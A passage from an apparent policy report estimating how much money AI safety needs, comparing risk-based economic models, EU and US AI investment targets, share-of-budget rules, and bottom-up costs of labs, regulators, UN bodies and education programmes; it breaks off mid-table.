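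Anthropic's computing bill is about $17.9 billion a year. Raising safety's share of it from 5% to 14.8% would take an extra $1.75 billion a year, roughly as much as all the philanthropic funders in Manifund's list expect to give in 2026. Salaries would be extra, and the sum would grow with the company's computing. Gan's shares are for the takeoff period, so this estimate would apply to 2030 only if that period fell in that year.

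The percentages depend on judgements, including the 75% itself, that Gan took from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan calls the results a conditional scenario, not an estimate. The main version also assumes that the danger ends with the takeoff period. In one test where the danger continues, a constant split chosen in advance leaves the chance of catastrophe at 99%.

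The model also has no safety target. A 51% chance of disaster is what the company can achieve while keeping customers' losses within the limit. Tripling that limit would lower the chance to 36%. To estimate the gap, someone must first choose an acceptable risk or sacrifice, and Gan's method can then calculate the computing needed.

### Putting extinction probabilities in a budget

All three models depend on a probability that nobody can measure. Growiec and Prettner list estimates of p(doom) ranging from below 0.01% (the AI researcher Yann LeCun) to above 95% (Eliezer Yudkowsky). A group of experienced forecasters gave 0.38%. Even when the cost is counted as the draft counts it, Jones's model gives a budget of zero with LeCun's figure and about 5% of GDP with the forecasters' figure.

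Different guesses can also give the same answer. To show that spending at least 1.8% of GDP could be justified, Jones multiplies an effectiveness figure, the risk and the value of life. The March draft uses 0.01 × 1% × 180, and the July slides use 0.1 × 0.1% × 180. Both give 1.8%, although the slides assume a tenth of the risk and ten times the effectiveness. In the full model, a risk of 0.1% is too low to justify any spending.

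Jones replies that an exact probability isn't necessary. The baseline of 1% is well below most surveyed researchers' estimates, and the simulations allow for risks close to zero. "The right number is way bigger than anything we're spending now," Jones told Gilson. In *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, the economist Danial Lashkari sees huge uncertainty about the underlying values but argues against abandoning important problems for lack of data. Growiec and Prettner ask what level of risk would be acceptable instead of predicting p(doom).

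Calculating with uncertain probabilities is reasonable, since the alternative is to pick a budget with no reasoning behind it. But drawing numbers from a range doesn't show that the range is right. In Jones's simulations, a risk of 1.9% is exactly as likely as one of 0.1%, and that choice is a large part of why the average is 8.1%.

A budget office could use these probabilities more safely by working backwards. Preventing the deaths of 340 million Americans, at $10 million each, is worth $3.4 quadrillion, so spending $1 billion is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of extinction by at least 1 in 3.4 million. A billion dollars lowers it by about 1 in 9 million on Jones's curve, which isn't enough, and by about 1 in 50,000 on the steeper curve, which is more than enough. The office would still have to judge which curve is closer to the truth, but it could do so for a particular programme instead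 of the whole future of AI.

This reasoning doesn't require special concern for distant generations. Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, argue that standard cost-benefit analysis already implies that governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes. They warn that arguments from the value of all future people would justify extreme sacrifices by people alive today, which a democratic government couldn't demand. Counting one future generation, as Jones does, is a mild version of the same argument. A budget should list the amount this adds on a separate line so that people who reject the argument can subtract it.

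The break-even test also ignores what else the money could do. One commenter on *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs*, a forum post claiming a shortage of more than a thousandfold, objects that global health programmes would save far more lives with near-certainty. This objection is serious for a donor with a fixed budget, but weaker for a government, which can pay for both if both are worth more than they cost.

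### Rules and delay as cheaper remedies

Governments can reduce the risk through regulation as well as by funding research. They could require tests before an AI model's release or limit how fast companies train new ones. Either rule might cost the public budget little more than the salaries of the people who enforce it. If a rule removes most of the risk, the need for research money could be much smaller than funding models based on the size of the risk imply.

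Jones agrees that slowing down might be one of the best remedies. The August slides list it among possible strategies, along with concentrating on narrow AI for uses such as medical research. Jones also suggests taxing the chips that AI companies use, which would slow the race a little and raise money for safety research. The model doesn't restrict "spending" to research grants. The 4% of GDP in the Covid comparison was mostly lost output, and the optimal spending on AI risk could likewise consist of growth a country gives up by moving more slowly.

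If the need includes the cost of slower development, the baseline also has to include revenue companies lose by holding models back, which a count of spending would normally leave out.

A long pause could also lead to many avoidable deaths if AI turned out to be good at medicine. The August slides summarise an earlier model in which Jones asked how much extinction risk people should accept in return for economic growth of 10% a year. Cautious people would accept 2% or less. But if AI also cured enough diseases to halve death rates, even very cautious people would accept about 25%, since they would otherwise die of something else.

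In Gan's scenario, a 12-month pause at the start would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 40%, a bigger fall than extra computing for safety achieves. But the 40% is a judgement used as an input to the model, and Gan doesn't claim to rank different kinds of policy. A better-supported result is that when capability research takes more than about 64% of a company's computing, getting the extra computing for safety by slowing that research harms customers less than cutting their service. Anthropic may already be past that point, since paying customers account for at most 27% of its computing bill.

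In Growiec and Prettner's model, the planner would usually rather not build the technology than accept a substantial risk, and they calculate the willingness to pay only for a world in which stopping is impossible. They think competition makes stopping hard, because a country that restrains its own companies gains little if other countries carry on.

### One country pays and everyone benefits

The same competition raises the question of who should pay. Jones compares American spending with the value of American lives, but a safer AI system protects people everywhere. On Jones's curve, spending $10 billion over a decade would prevent about 380 expected deaths in the United States, at $26 million each, which is more than double what American regulators would normally pay. Across the world's 8 billion people, the same spending would prevent about 9,000 expected deaths, at $1.1 million each,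 which is well below what those regulators would normally pay.

So a country that considers only its own interests might decide to spend nothing, even when a group of countries would all benefit from sharing the cost. Each country also has a reason to wait for others to pay. Jones could answer that large spending is worthwhile for the United States alone if the cost is counted as in the draft, but once the full cost is counted, that holds only if the risk is higher or the spending brings better returns.

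Growiec and Prettner avoid the problem by assuming that countries share the cost in proportion to their consumption. Avoiding certain extinction in a century would then take 64% of US GDP, or $17.3 trillion at 2023 levels. No existing treaty commits countries to share the cost this way. Jones looks to the agreements and institutions that have kept nuclear weapons in check, but told Gilson that AI may be harder to contain because billions of people could have access to it.

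An estimate for 2030 should therefore state which countries' lives it counts and which countries would pay. Subtracting one government's budget from a need based on everyone's lives would give the whole world's shortfall, and that government might reasonably argue that other countries should cover most of it.

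## Setting the target as a share or a round sum

Many official targets are a share of a budget, a share of GDP or a round yearly sum. A government or a group of researchers names the figure without starting from a risk or a list of programmes, and that figure becomes the need. People who disagree about how dangerous AI is can still agree on such a number, and it is easy to remember and to compare between countries. But it usually doesn't specify what the money would buy or who would pay. It may not even define what counts as spending on AI, and in the EU the lack of a definition determined whether governments could say they had met their target.

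### Europe's €20 billion a year

In April 2018 the European Commission called for €20 billion of public and private investment in AI by the end of 2020. Its argument relied mostly on comparisons with rivals. Private AI investment in 2016 was about €2.4–3.2 billion in Europe and €10 billion in Asia, according to Silicon UK's *EU Calls For €20bn Artificial Intelligence Cash Injection*. The Commission also opened its strategy by comparing AI to the steam engine and electricity, as Warso and Keseru point out. These are reasons to spend more, but they don't justify choosing €20 billion over €10 billion or €40 billion.

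The annual target then stayed at €20 billion, but the date for reaching it moved back. In the Coordinated Plan of December 2018, the Commission and member states aimed for €20 billion of investment in "research and innovation in AI" by the end of 2020, then more than €20 billion every year for a decade, according to EUbusiness. After a review in 2021, the aim became to raise investment gradually to €20 billion a year by 2030. Investing €15 billion in 2022 would have missed the original target but not the revised one.

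The European Court of Auditors' *EU Artificial intelligence ambition* (2024) calls the targets too vague. The Commission hadn't said what results it expected from the money or how much each member state should contribute, and it hadn't updated the sums since 2018. The auditors recommended reassessing the target.

*AI Watch* (Evas, Sipinen and colleagues, 2022) estimates that the EU invested €12.7–16 billion in AI in 2020, which was €4–7.3 billion short of the €20 billion target. The Commission researchers applied estimated AI shares to total spending in four categories: skills, research and development (R&D), data and equipment, and less tangible assets such as brands, design and company organisation.

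*Advancing the measurement of investments in artificial intelligence* (Fonteneau, Mollins and colleagues, 2025), a joint project of the OECD and the Commission, used the same four categories and estimated investment in 2023 at €257 billion, with a range of €220–294 billion. Skills made up 41% of the total, data and equipment 37%, R&D 13% and the less tangible assets 9%. The OECD's *What gets measured gets managed* said the EU had "largely met" its target, which understates the result, since the estimate is nearly 13 times the target.

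Most of the increase since 2020 comes from the newer method's much higher AI shares, though some of it is real. For data and equipment, the older method used AI's share of all information and communications technology (ICT) patents worldwide, 1.31%. The newer method uses a separate share for each country, based on a broader way of identifying AI patents. These shares average 27.9%. For the pay of ICT specialists, the older method estimated the share working on AI from the number of AI graduates. The newer one uses the number of university places on courses with AI content, which gives a far higher share.

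Dividing each country's 2023 figures by its AI share gives the total spending before the adjustment, roughly €430 billion for data and equipment and €640 billion for the pay of ICT specialists. The last column of the table applies the older average shares to those totals.

| Item | Average AI share, older method | Average AI share, newer method | Published 2023 estimate | 2023 estimate with older shares |
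|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay of ICT specialists | 1.05% | 15.6% | €101 billion | About €7 billion |
| Data and equipment | 1.31% | 27.9% | €95 billion | About €6 billion |

These two items make up €197 billion of the €257 billion, or more than three-quarters. With the older shares, they fall to about €12 billion. Adding everything else at its 2020 level, about €8 billion, gives a total of roughly €20 billion. The calculation is rough because it uses average shares and leaves out equipment in three countries with no AI patents. But it suggests that under the older definition the EU was only just reaching its target in 2023, rather than far exceeding it as it does under the wider definition.

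The newer method would also have made the target pointless from the start, because it puts data and equipment alone at about €20 billion in 2015, three years before the Commission chose that figure.

Some of the newer shares are hard to believe. Lithuania's AI patents equal 133% of its ICT patents, because the two definitions only partly overlap, so the method puts the country's AI investment in equipment above its total investment in equipment. In Romania, 57% of ICT specialists count as AI specialists, yet the method puts AI investment in computers and software at zero because the country had no AI patents. When Fonteneau and colleagues tried a different mix of shares, Romania's total rose from €3.8 billion to €6.7 billion, while the EU total fell by only 6%.

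The published range doesn't cover the uncertainty about definitions. Fonteneau and colleagues produced it by raising and lowering the AI shares according to how much they vary between countries, which moves the total by about 14% either way. Going back to the older shares would cut the total by more than 90%.

The OECD's *Measuring AI investment* describes the method as experimental, but the European Commission (2026) plans to use it in an official AI Observatory. New international accounting rules that treat AI as a separate asset should produce better figures, but Fonteneau and colleagues expect the first national estimates under those rules only by 2029 or 2030. A 2030 target set now will probably have no official baseline until that year.

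The Commission now has a larger round-sum target of €200 billion, which it hopes to mobilise. Science|Business' *EU to invest €50B to ‘supercharge’ innovation in artificial intelligence* (2025) gives the period as five years. That is €40 billion a year, less than a sixth of what the EU was already investing in 2023 by the newer method's estimate. Neither method has a category for safety.

### Doubling to $32 billion

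The US target came with a growth path. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an independent body chaired by the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, reported in March 2021. In the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence's *Accelerating AI Innovation*, it recommended doubling federal funding for non-defence AI research every year until it reached $32 billion in fiscal 2026. Funding had been just under $1 billion in fiscal 2020. Starting from $1 billion in 2021, the path is:

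| Fiscal year | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target, $ billion | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |

A path like this is politically convenient because the politicians who accept it need to find only an extra $1 billion in the following year, leaving the rest to later politicians. The five increased budgets add up to $62 billion, and more than half of that falls in the last year.

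The commission justified the $32 billion by saying it would bring AI spending close to federal spending on biomedical research. The National Institutes of Health, which funds most of that research, had a budget of $41 billion in 2020. The comparison shows that the government can run a research programme this large, but not that AI research needs one.

The Washington Times (2021) reported that the commission proposed allocations agency by agency, down to $1 million for the State Department to track public opinion. The same article gives the total as $40 billion. That is probably the $32 billion plus a separate defence target of $8 billion by 2025, which AIP, a physics organisation that covers science policy, reported. Comparing $40 billion with non-defence spending would overstate the gap by $8 billion, a quarter of the original target.

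The government invested roughly $3.3 billion in non-defence AI research in fiscal 2025, according to CSIS's *Innovation Lightbulb*, far below the target of $16 billion. Spending had grown about 27% a year since 2020, to more than three times its level that year. Reaching $32 billion in 2026 would have taken a nearly tenfold increase in one year. If spending kept growing at 27% a year, it would reach that level in about 2035.

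The $12.7 billion shortfall from the path in 2025 covers AI research of all kinds, so it isn't a funding gap for AI safety. The commission wanted the money mainly to keep the United States ahead of China. CSIS argues that companies underinvest in work such as interpretability (finding out how models reach their answers), cybersecurity and privacy, because much of the benefit goes to others. That argument supports public funding for those subjects but doesn't establish how much of the $32 billion they should get.

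The commission also recommended that the government spend at least 1% of GDP on research in all sciences. That share had peaked at 1.86% in 1964 and fallen to 0.61% by 2017. The commission based its target on past budgets, without the estimates of risk and benefit behind the GDP percentages in Jones's model. A target set as a share of GDP stays fairly stable because GDP is well measured and rarely changes by more than a few percent a year, whereas AI spending is harder to measure and changes faster.

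### A third of research budgets

The best-known share target for safety comes from *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* by Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023), published in *Science* in May 2024. They call on large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI R&D budgets on safety and ethical use. Their broad definition of safety includes making models more reliable in unfamiliar situations, testing for dangerous abilities and reducing bias.

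Bengio and colleagues point out that only an estimated 1–3% of AI publications concern safety, while investment in training the most advanced models was tripling every year. They describe spending a third on safety as "comparable" to what the funders spend on making AI more capable. That is roughly true if another third goes to other things, but safety gets only half as much as capabilities if they receive all the rest. They don't estimate what the research would cost, so the fraction is a judgement about priorities.

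The table shows how much a third would be for several budgets. The national figures for 2023 follow the method of Fonteneau and colleagues, and Anthropic's row is again based on the assumption that 60% to 73% of its computing bill goes to research.

| AI research budget | Year | Amount | One-third |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, public and private | 2023 | €33.4 billion | €11.1 billion |
| UK, public and private | 2023 | €5.0 billion | €1.7 billion |
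| US, public and private | 2023 | €89.8 billion | €29.9 billion |
| US, public sector only | 2023 | €23.4 billion | €7.8 billion |
| US, federal non-defence (CSIS) | Fiscal 2025 | $3.3 billion | $1.1 billion |
| Anthropic, research computing only | 2026 | $10.7–13.1 billion | $3.6–4.4 billion |

The two rows for the US public sector show the same problem as the EU's target. Fonteneau and colleagues multiply all research spending in public administration, education and health by AI's share of patents and publications. CSIS counts only federal non-defence AI research. Depending on which estimate is used, the same rule would require the US government to spend about $1 billion or several times as much, so the rule's supporters and opponents could each choose the figure they prefer.

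Anthropic's safety research uses an estimated $644–784 million of computing a year, so reaching a third would take roughly another $2.9–3.6 billion. This is more than Manifund expects philanthropic funders to give in total in 2026. But the computing estimate may leave out some of the work on Bengio and colleagues' list, in which case the company is closer to a third.

A more recent proposal sets safety's share of total computing rather than of research budgets. *How to pace the US frontier*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, suggests that the US government require AI companies to use at least 70% of their computing to serve customers and at least 25% for safety research. That would leave at most 5% for making AI more capable. For Anthropic, 25% would be about $4.5 billion a year, close to the top of the range for the one-third rule.

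A regulator would struggle to tell safety work from capability work, so the AI Futures Project wants companies to publish the results of the required safety work and most of its code. A company that secretly used the computing reserved for safety to improve its products would then pay the whole cost but share the benefit with its competitors. But researchers might avoid testing the company's newest methods for fear of revealing them. The group suggests starting with a minimum of about 5% of computing, low enough that little would be lost if companies misused all of it, and raising the minimum once the rule works.

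### When the denominator moves

A target set as a share of a budget changes whenever the budget does. Suppose a company spends $6 billion on AI research and needs $2 billion of safety work, so the target is set at a third. If the research budget doubles because the company builds more data centres, the target rises to $4 billion, even if the safety work still costs $2 billion. If the budget instead halves because investors lose interest, the target falls to $1 billion, even though the models already in use are as dangerous as before.

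The effect is large at current growth rates. In Gan's scenario, a company's computing doubles every six months, so a constant 5% share for safety provides eight times as much computing after 18 months.

But faster development may need proportionately more safety work. Companies release more models, each of which needs testing, and more capable systems can fail in ways that older tests miss. Gan's model builds this in by assuming that the speed of safety learning depends on safety's share of computing rather than the amount. On that assumption, the company needs eight times as much safety computing after 18 months just to keep learning at the same speed. However, nobody has measured how the cost of safety work changes as AI budgets grow.

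The reply is convincing for some kinds of work and weak for others. Monitoring AI agents costs more as people use more of them, so a percentage of computing is a reasonable guide. The cost of testing depends more on the number of new models. Drafting a law or negotiating a treaty costs about the same whether companies train their models on 100,000 chips or a million.

In a hypothetical example, policy work costs a fixed $500 million a year, testing costs $20 million for each of 25 models, and monitoring costs 2% of a $50 billion computing bill. The total is $2 billion, or 4% of the bill. If the bill doubles and companies release 35 models, the total rises to $3.2 billion. A target fixed at 4% of the bill also rises, but to $4 billion, a quarter more than needed.

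A 2030 target set as a share of spending can depend more on the spending forecast than on the share chosen. A third of US spending on AI research will be about €58 billion in 2030 if that spending grows by 10% a year from its 2023 level, and about €188 billion if it grows by 30% a year. Using a quarter instead of a third would lower either figure by only 25%.

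## Adding up the cost of programmes

In bottom-up costing, an estimator states an outcome, lists the tasks needed to reach it, prices the staff, computing and overhead for each task, and adds up the results. The total doesn't double when an AI company doubles its spending, as a target of a third of research budgets would. Anyone who disagrees with one of the numbers can replace it and redo the sum.

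The outcome has to be specific enough to reveal a missing task. "Make AI safer" could justify any list, whereas "examine every new model from the ten largest developers" implies a certain number of examiners, computers to run the tests on, and lawyers for when a developer refuses to cooperate. The sum is then

yearly cost = staff × loaded cost + computing + outside contracts + contingency

Loaded cost already includes managers, so adding them as extra staff would count them twice. The examples below use 2026 prices where possible, and any quantity without a source is an assumption.

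### A research laboratory

Suppose the intended outcome is a laboratory that can pursue several approaches to keeping advanced AI under control and test each one properly. It has 50 researchers and engineers, who cost $600,000 each, based on outsiders' guesses for Anthropic's safety staff. As a first guess, computing costs $200,000 per researcher.

- Staff: 50 × $600,000 = $30 million
- Computing: 50 × $200,000 = $10 million
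- Contingency at 10%: $4 million
- Total: $44 million a year

Coefficient Giving's 2026 grant to Resolution provides a check. According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, $108 million is unconditional and $52 million depends on hiring success and computing needs. Resolution aims to have 40 to 80 staff two years after its launch. The announcement doesn't give the length of the grant, so we have to assume one.

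With an average of 20 staff in the first year, 45 in the second and 60 in the third, Resolution would pay for 125 person-years of work. At $600,000 per person-year, they would cost $75 million. The unconditional money would leave $33 million for computing and a small regranting budget, or $264,000 per person-year. Adding the conditional money would raise the remainder to $85 million, or $680,000 per person-year. The higher figure is an upper limit, since some of the conditional money would presumably pay for extra staff.

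The first guess of $200,000 was therefore probably too low. Using $264,000 to $680,000 raises the example laboratory's cost to between $48 million and $70 million a year. If the grant lasts only two years, even its unconditional part would leave more than $1 million per person-year for computing, so the grant's length matters more than any other assumption here.

Resolution may also be an unusually expensive model to copy, since its grant is Coefficient's largest for AI safety. By comparison, FAR.AI's commitments for 2025, which also cover work to build the field, were over $30 million. Resolution says it pays well above nonprofit norms, though it doesn't match the equity that leading AI companies offer.

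University projects look far cheaper. The Alignment Project's grants in 2025 ranged from £50,000 to £1 million, according to UK AISI. The programme has £27 million in total and has announced 60 grants, so the average can't be more than £450,000. But a grant of this size often covers only a project's extra costs, because the university already employs the professor and owns the building. Multiplying the average grant by the number of projects needed in 2030 would leave out the cost of the professor and the building.

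Buying AI labour changes the total cost. Resolution wants AI systems to do much of the mathematics and run many of the experiments. It expects most of its impact to come from automating research successfully, "which means lots of tokens", the units in which companies sell the use of their models. It first sought $100–150 million and is preparing to raise at least ten times as much if it can show that many automated investigations work in parallel.

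In the example laboratory, computing costs $264,000 per researcher and makes up 31% of the cost before contingency. If the laboratory buys ten times as much computing without hiring more staff, that share rises to 81% and the total to about $178 million a year. Multiplying headcount by loaded cost would then miss most of the need. An estimate for 2030 should include both the amount of AI work the laboratory will buy and the price of that work, because the price of a given task may fall a lot by then.

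More AI labour also creates work for people. Resolution warns that AI systems make mistakes that are hard to catch where research depends on judgement. People have to check the results, and a laboratory may need expensive security before AI companies will let it use their newest models. These costs belong in the budget even if the AI does the research almost for free.

The number of laboratories also needs justifying. Resolution lists five research areas of interest, including the theory of how neural networks learn and methods for supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors. Funding two laboratories in each area, so that one can check the other, would require ten laboratories, which would cost $480–700 million a year. But Resolution argues for putting several areas in one organisation, because separate groups exchange ideas too slowly. If it is right, a few larger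 laboratories might do the work of ten. Either plan depends on finding enough experienced researchers, who are already in short supply.

### An office that examines the largest developers

For regulation, suppose a government wants an office that examines new models from ten developers, reads their incident reports and enforces the rules. Illinois's new law has a usable definition of such developers. Its heaviest duties fall on companies with annual revenue above $500 million that are responsible for models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations (Cooley, 2026).

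| Task | Staff |
|---|---|
| Examining models and safety plans, 12 people per developer | 120 |
| Specialist tests for biological, cyber and loss-of-control risks | 60 |
| Handling incident reports at all hours | 20 |
| Legal work and enforcement | 30 |
| Writing rules and working with other governments | 20 |
| **Total** | **250** |

The staff would cost $100 million a year at $400,000 each, and computing might add $15 million. The office would also commission outside tests, and two Founders Pledge grants give a rough idea of the price. Founders Pledge gave Apart Research $200,000 for a six-month task force testing how well AI models manipulate people, and gave FAR.AI $500,000 for related work, both to help the EU AI Office. Sixteen commissions at the higher price would cost $8 million, bringing the total to $123 million a year, about twelve times the ceiling on the American testing centre's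 budget.

For comparison, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission had roughly 2,900 posts and a budget of about $940 million in fiscal 2024. That is $325,000 per post including contracts, so $400,000 is a plausible loaded cost for a technical regulator. The country has 94 operating commercial reactors, so the commission has about 31 staff and $10 million per reactor, compared with 25 staff and $12 million per developer in the example.

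The similarity is partly luck. The commission also oversees fuel plants and radioactive material in hospitals and industry, so the cost per reactor is lower than $10 million. A reactor stays in one place for decades, and inspectors can compare it with detailed engineering standards. AI developers may release several models a year, customers use them in ways that nobody tested, and regulators haven't agreed on what counts as safe enough. An AI office would have to spend more of its time developing tests, and a budget copied from a mature regulator wouldn't cover that extra work.

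Fees could pay for much of the office. The nuclear commission recovers more than four-fifths of its budget in fees from the companies it regulates. In fiscal 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration charged about $4.3 million for each new drug application that included clinical data. If AI developers paid the same for each of 25 new models, they would contribute $108 million, or 88% of the office's cost.

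However, a drug company pays because it can't sell the drug without approval. Most AI laws let developers release models without a licence, so a fee per model would need a different legal basis. Income from that fee would also fall if companies released fewer, larger models, even if each one needed more scrutiny. An annual charge based on revenue would bring in a steadier income. Either fee would reduce the amount taxpayers have to provide, but not the total the office needs. A gap estimate should therefore count the office's full cost as need and only fees that are already law as expected spending.

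Illinois will also make companies pay for audits. From 2028, each large developer must hire an independent auditor every year, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that, of the three states with similar laws, only Illinois requires this, and that its rules also cover the auditor's conflicts of interest and publication of the report.

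The audits haven't started, so there is no established price. Suppose eight people work for four months at a loaded cost of $400,000 a year, and the audit firm charges twice its costs:

8 × 4/12 × $400,000 × 2 = $2.1 million

Ten developers would pay $21 million a year between them. For the smallest company the law covers, $2.1 million is about 0.4% of revenue.

The scope of the audit could change this price a lot. Skadden describes an audit of compliance with the law and an assessment of internal controls, while DLA Piper (2026) refers to the part of the law on safety frameworks. Neither description clearly requires the auditor to repeat the developer's tests, which would need more staff and a lot of computing. Cooley compares the requirement to the audits under the EU's Digital Services Act, a law on online platforms. Fees for those audits would be better evidence of the price than the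 eight-person guess.

The state still has to pay people to read the audit reports and act on them. The example office's staff list already includes these people, so an estimator should add the audit fees but no extra staff for this work.

### A scientific panel and a verification agency

The UN's scientific panel on AI is cheap enough that its costs can be estimated in detail. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025) provides for 40 members, one main report a year and up to two updates to the Assembly. The same resolution creates a yearly global dialogue of up to two days. It sets no budget for either, but asks the Secretary-General to support both "within existing resources and mandates" and invites voluntary contributions.

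In *Secretary-General's Press Conference on the Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence*, a journalist asked António Guterres how an organisation that was running out of money would pay for the panel. Guterres replied that there would be many ways to find funding. The UN had just cut its 2026 budget to $3.45 billion, about $270 million less than in 2025, according to IISD's *UN's USD 3.45 Billion Budget for 2026 Reflects Deep Cuts*.

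The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate science for governments, publishes the unit costs it uses. IPCC (2025) budgets 4,000 Swiss francs per trip, plus 17% for meeting costs. A day's meeting costs 70,000 francs for the full panel and 30,000 for its bureau, a smaller group of elected scientists. Applying these costs to the AI panel, with three meetings of three days each, gives:

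| Item | Calculation | Swiss francs |
|---|---|---|
| Travel | 40 members × 3 trips × 4,000 × 1.17 | 562,000 |
| Panel meetings | 9 days × 30,000 | 270,000 |
| Global dialogue | 2 days × 70,000 | 140,000 |
| Secretariat | Same as the IPCC's | 2,881,000 |
| Publications and communications | Same as the IPCC's | 649,000 |
| Scientific support unit | Same as the IPCC's in Malaysia | 621,000 |
| **Total** | | **5.1 million** |

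At $1.25 to the franc, that is $6.4 million a year, about half the IPCC's 2025 budget of 10.4 million francs. The AI panel's staff would come on loan from several UN bodies, according to the United Nations' *FAQ*, so the cash cost could be lower, but those bodies would lose staff time for other work. The United Nations' *Programme budget implications of draft resolution A/C.1/79/L.39*, a cost statement for a 21-member panel on the effects of nuclear war, might be an even closer comparison.

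An agency that verifies an AI treaty would be much more expensive. People who propose one often point to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries don't divert nuclear material to weapons. IAEA's *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (2025) gives several totals for 2026, and choosing the wrong one can more than quadruple the comparison:

- €758.9 million for "total resources"
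- €442.1 million for the regular budget
- €171.4 million for nuclear verification

The largest total includes €187.6 million for activities that have no funding yet, which makes it a third larger than the agency's funded budget. It also includes help with cancer treatment, farming and other work that an AI verification agency wouldn't do. The verification line is the best match, but it leaves out management and administration. Adding a proportional share of those costs brings it to about €219 million, or $256 million at $1.17 to the euro.

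Even the IAEA is a weak comparison for the cost of an AI agency. Its inspectors can measure and seal nuclear material, but methods for proving how a computer chip has been used are much less developed, so an AI agency would need money for research before it needed many inspectors. On the other hand, the IAEA has 180 member states, while a treaty on the largest AI systems might begin with a handful of countries and their biggest data centres.

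### The proposed global fund for AI

The largest UN proposal is a fund to help poorer countries use and govern AI. The UN's *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025) suggests an initial $1 billion to $3 billion to help a group of countries build basic capacity over two to four years. Each country would get a minimum of computing power, data, skills and adaptable models, as well as a national strategy and the ability to take part in international talks.

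The proposal describes in some detail what a country should have at the end, but doesn't estimate what it would cost. If the fund covered all 92 countries that the UN classes as vulnerable, each would get between $2.7 million a year ($1 billion over four years) and $16 million a year ($3 billion over two). If it covered only the 48 that recent announcements may not cover, each would get between $5 million and $31 million a year. The UN expects the minimum to be of similar size in every country, so costing two or three countries properly would narrow this range a lot.

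In February 2026 Guterres set the target at $3 billion, the top of the range. UN News' *From India, Guterres calls for $3 billion fund* (2026) quotes the justification that it is "less than one per cent of the annual revenue of a single tech company". This shows that the world can afford the fund, but by that standard it could also afford one of $1 billion or $6 billion.

The proposed sources of money may also raise less than expected. One idea is for technology platforms to donate 0.01–0.05% of the value of certain transactions. Raising $1 billion a year that way would require $2 trillion to $10 trillion of transactions annually. The UN points to a charge on airline tickets that has raised over $2.5 billion for the health agency Unitaid since 2006. At that rate, roughly $130 million a year, raising $3 billion would take about 23 years.

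Very little of the fund would count as strict AI safety. If a tenth of it went to training regulators and helping countries join safety talks, that share would add between $25 million and $150 million a year to the need, depending on the fund's size and how long it runs. Including the whole fund would add $250 million to $1.5 billion a year.

Other initiatives overlap with it. *AfDB and UNDP Move AI 10 Billion Into Implementation* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that the African Development Bank and the UN Development Programme are starting their own AI 10 Billion Initiative in five countries. An African summit in 2025 announced a $60 billion fund. The UN warns that several announcements don't identify where the money will come from, so an estimator should subtract only money that has a known source and pays for the same things.

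### Education and engagement

The formula for education is short:

cost = people reached × cost per person

Britain's TechFirst programme gives a rough unit cost for schools. Its schools strand has £24 million to reach 1 million pupils over three years, or £24 (about $32) per pupil. The strand teaches digital and AI skills, so the example assumes that a short course on AI's risks would cost the same. It excludes teachers' salaries, which schools already pay.

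Suppose a facilitator leads eight adults through six weekly sessions, spends three hours on each including preparation, and earns $50 an hour. This would cost $113 per person, and administration might bring it to $150. Citizens' assemblies, in which randomly selected people study a question and make recommendations, cost far more per member. Climate Assembly UK spent about £520,000 on 108 members in 2020, or £4,800 each. France's climate convention had a budget of about €5.4 million for 150 members, or €36,000 each.

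| Programme | Cost per person | Small population | Large population |
|---|---|---|---|
| School course | $32 | 750,000 pupils, about one British year group: $24 million | 1.3 billion people aged 10–19 worldwide: $42 billion |
| Adult course | $150 | 100,000 officials, teachers and journalists: $15 million | 270 million US adults: $41 billion |
| Citizens' assembly | $6,400–42,000 | One assembly of 100 people: $0.6–4.2 million | One in each of 193 UN member states: $124–813 million |

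Doubling the unit cost of the school course doubles the total, but offering the course to the world's teenagers instead of one British year group multiplies the total by more than 1,700. The assembly costs the most per member but the least overall, because its hundred members represent a whole country. Estimators should therefore put more effort into justifying who needs a programme than into refining its unit cost.

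Media work costs even less per person. *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism* (Tani, 2026) reports that the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism has pledged to spend $10 million on coverage of AI by the end of 2027. If 20 million people read the articles, the cost is 50 cents per reader. But reading one article isn't equivalent to taking a course, so adding readers and students together would be meaningless.

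The cost per person who finishes can be much higher than the cost per enrolment. In *The MOOC Pivot* (2019), Reich and Ruipérez-Valiente found that only about 3% of people who registered for Harvard and MIT's free online courses in 2017–18 completed them. At that rate, an online course that costs $5 per enrolment costs about $160 per graduate. The facilitated course costs $200 per graduate if three-quarters of people finish it, or about $40 more.

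Most of the good evidence on whether such programmes work comes from other subjects. Guess and colleagues (2020) ran randomised trials of brief tips on spotting false news. The tips improved people's ability to tell mainstream headlines from false ones by 26.5% in the United States and 17.5% among well-educated people in India, but had no measurable effect in a mostly rural Indian sample. Programmes with the same cost per person may therefore work in some populations and not in others.

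Fishkin and colleagues (2021) studied 523 American voters who spent a long weekend discussing policy. Republicans and Democrats moved closer together on many of the most divisive proposals, compared with a control group. This is decent evidence that deliberation changes participants' views, but not that a recommendation from a hundred people changes the views of millions or that a government will follow it.

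The UN's evidence on training officials is weaker. It reports that over 87% of graduates of a German programme on AI governance "have implemented national AI strategies within 18 months". But the UN gives no comparison group, and countries that send officials on such a course are probably already planning a strategy. None of these results shows that public education makes AI systems safer. Anyone estimating how much funding education needs has to explain how it would do so, for example by saying which decisions better-informed voters or officials would make differently.

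### Adding the examples together

Combining the examples requires choosing how many of each programme the world needs. The table assumes ten laboratories, regulatory offices in three places, and courses for 10 million pupils and 100,000 adults. It leaves out audit fees, which companies pay, and the global fund for AI.

| Category | Programmes | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
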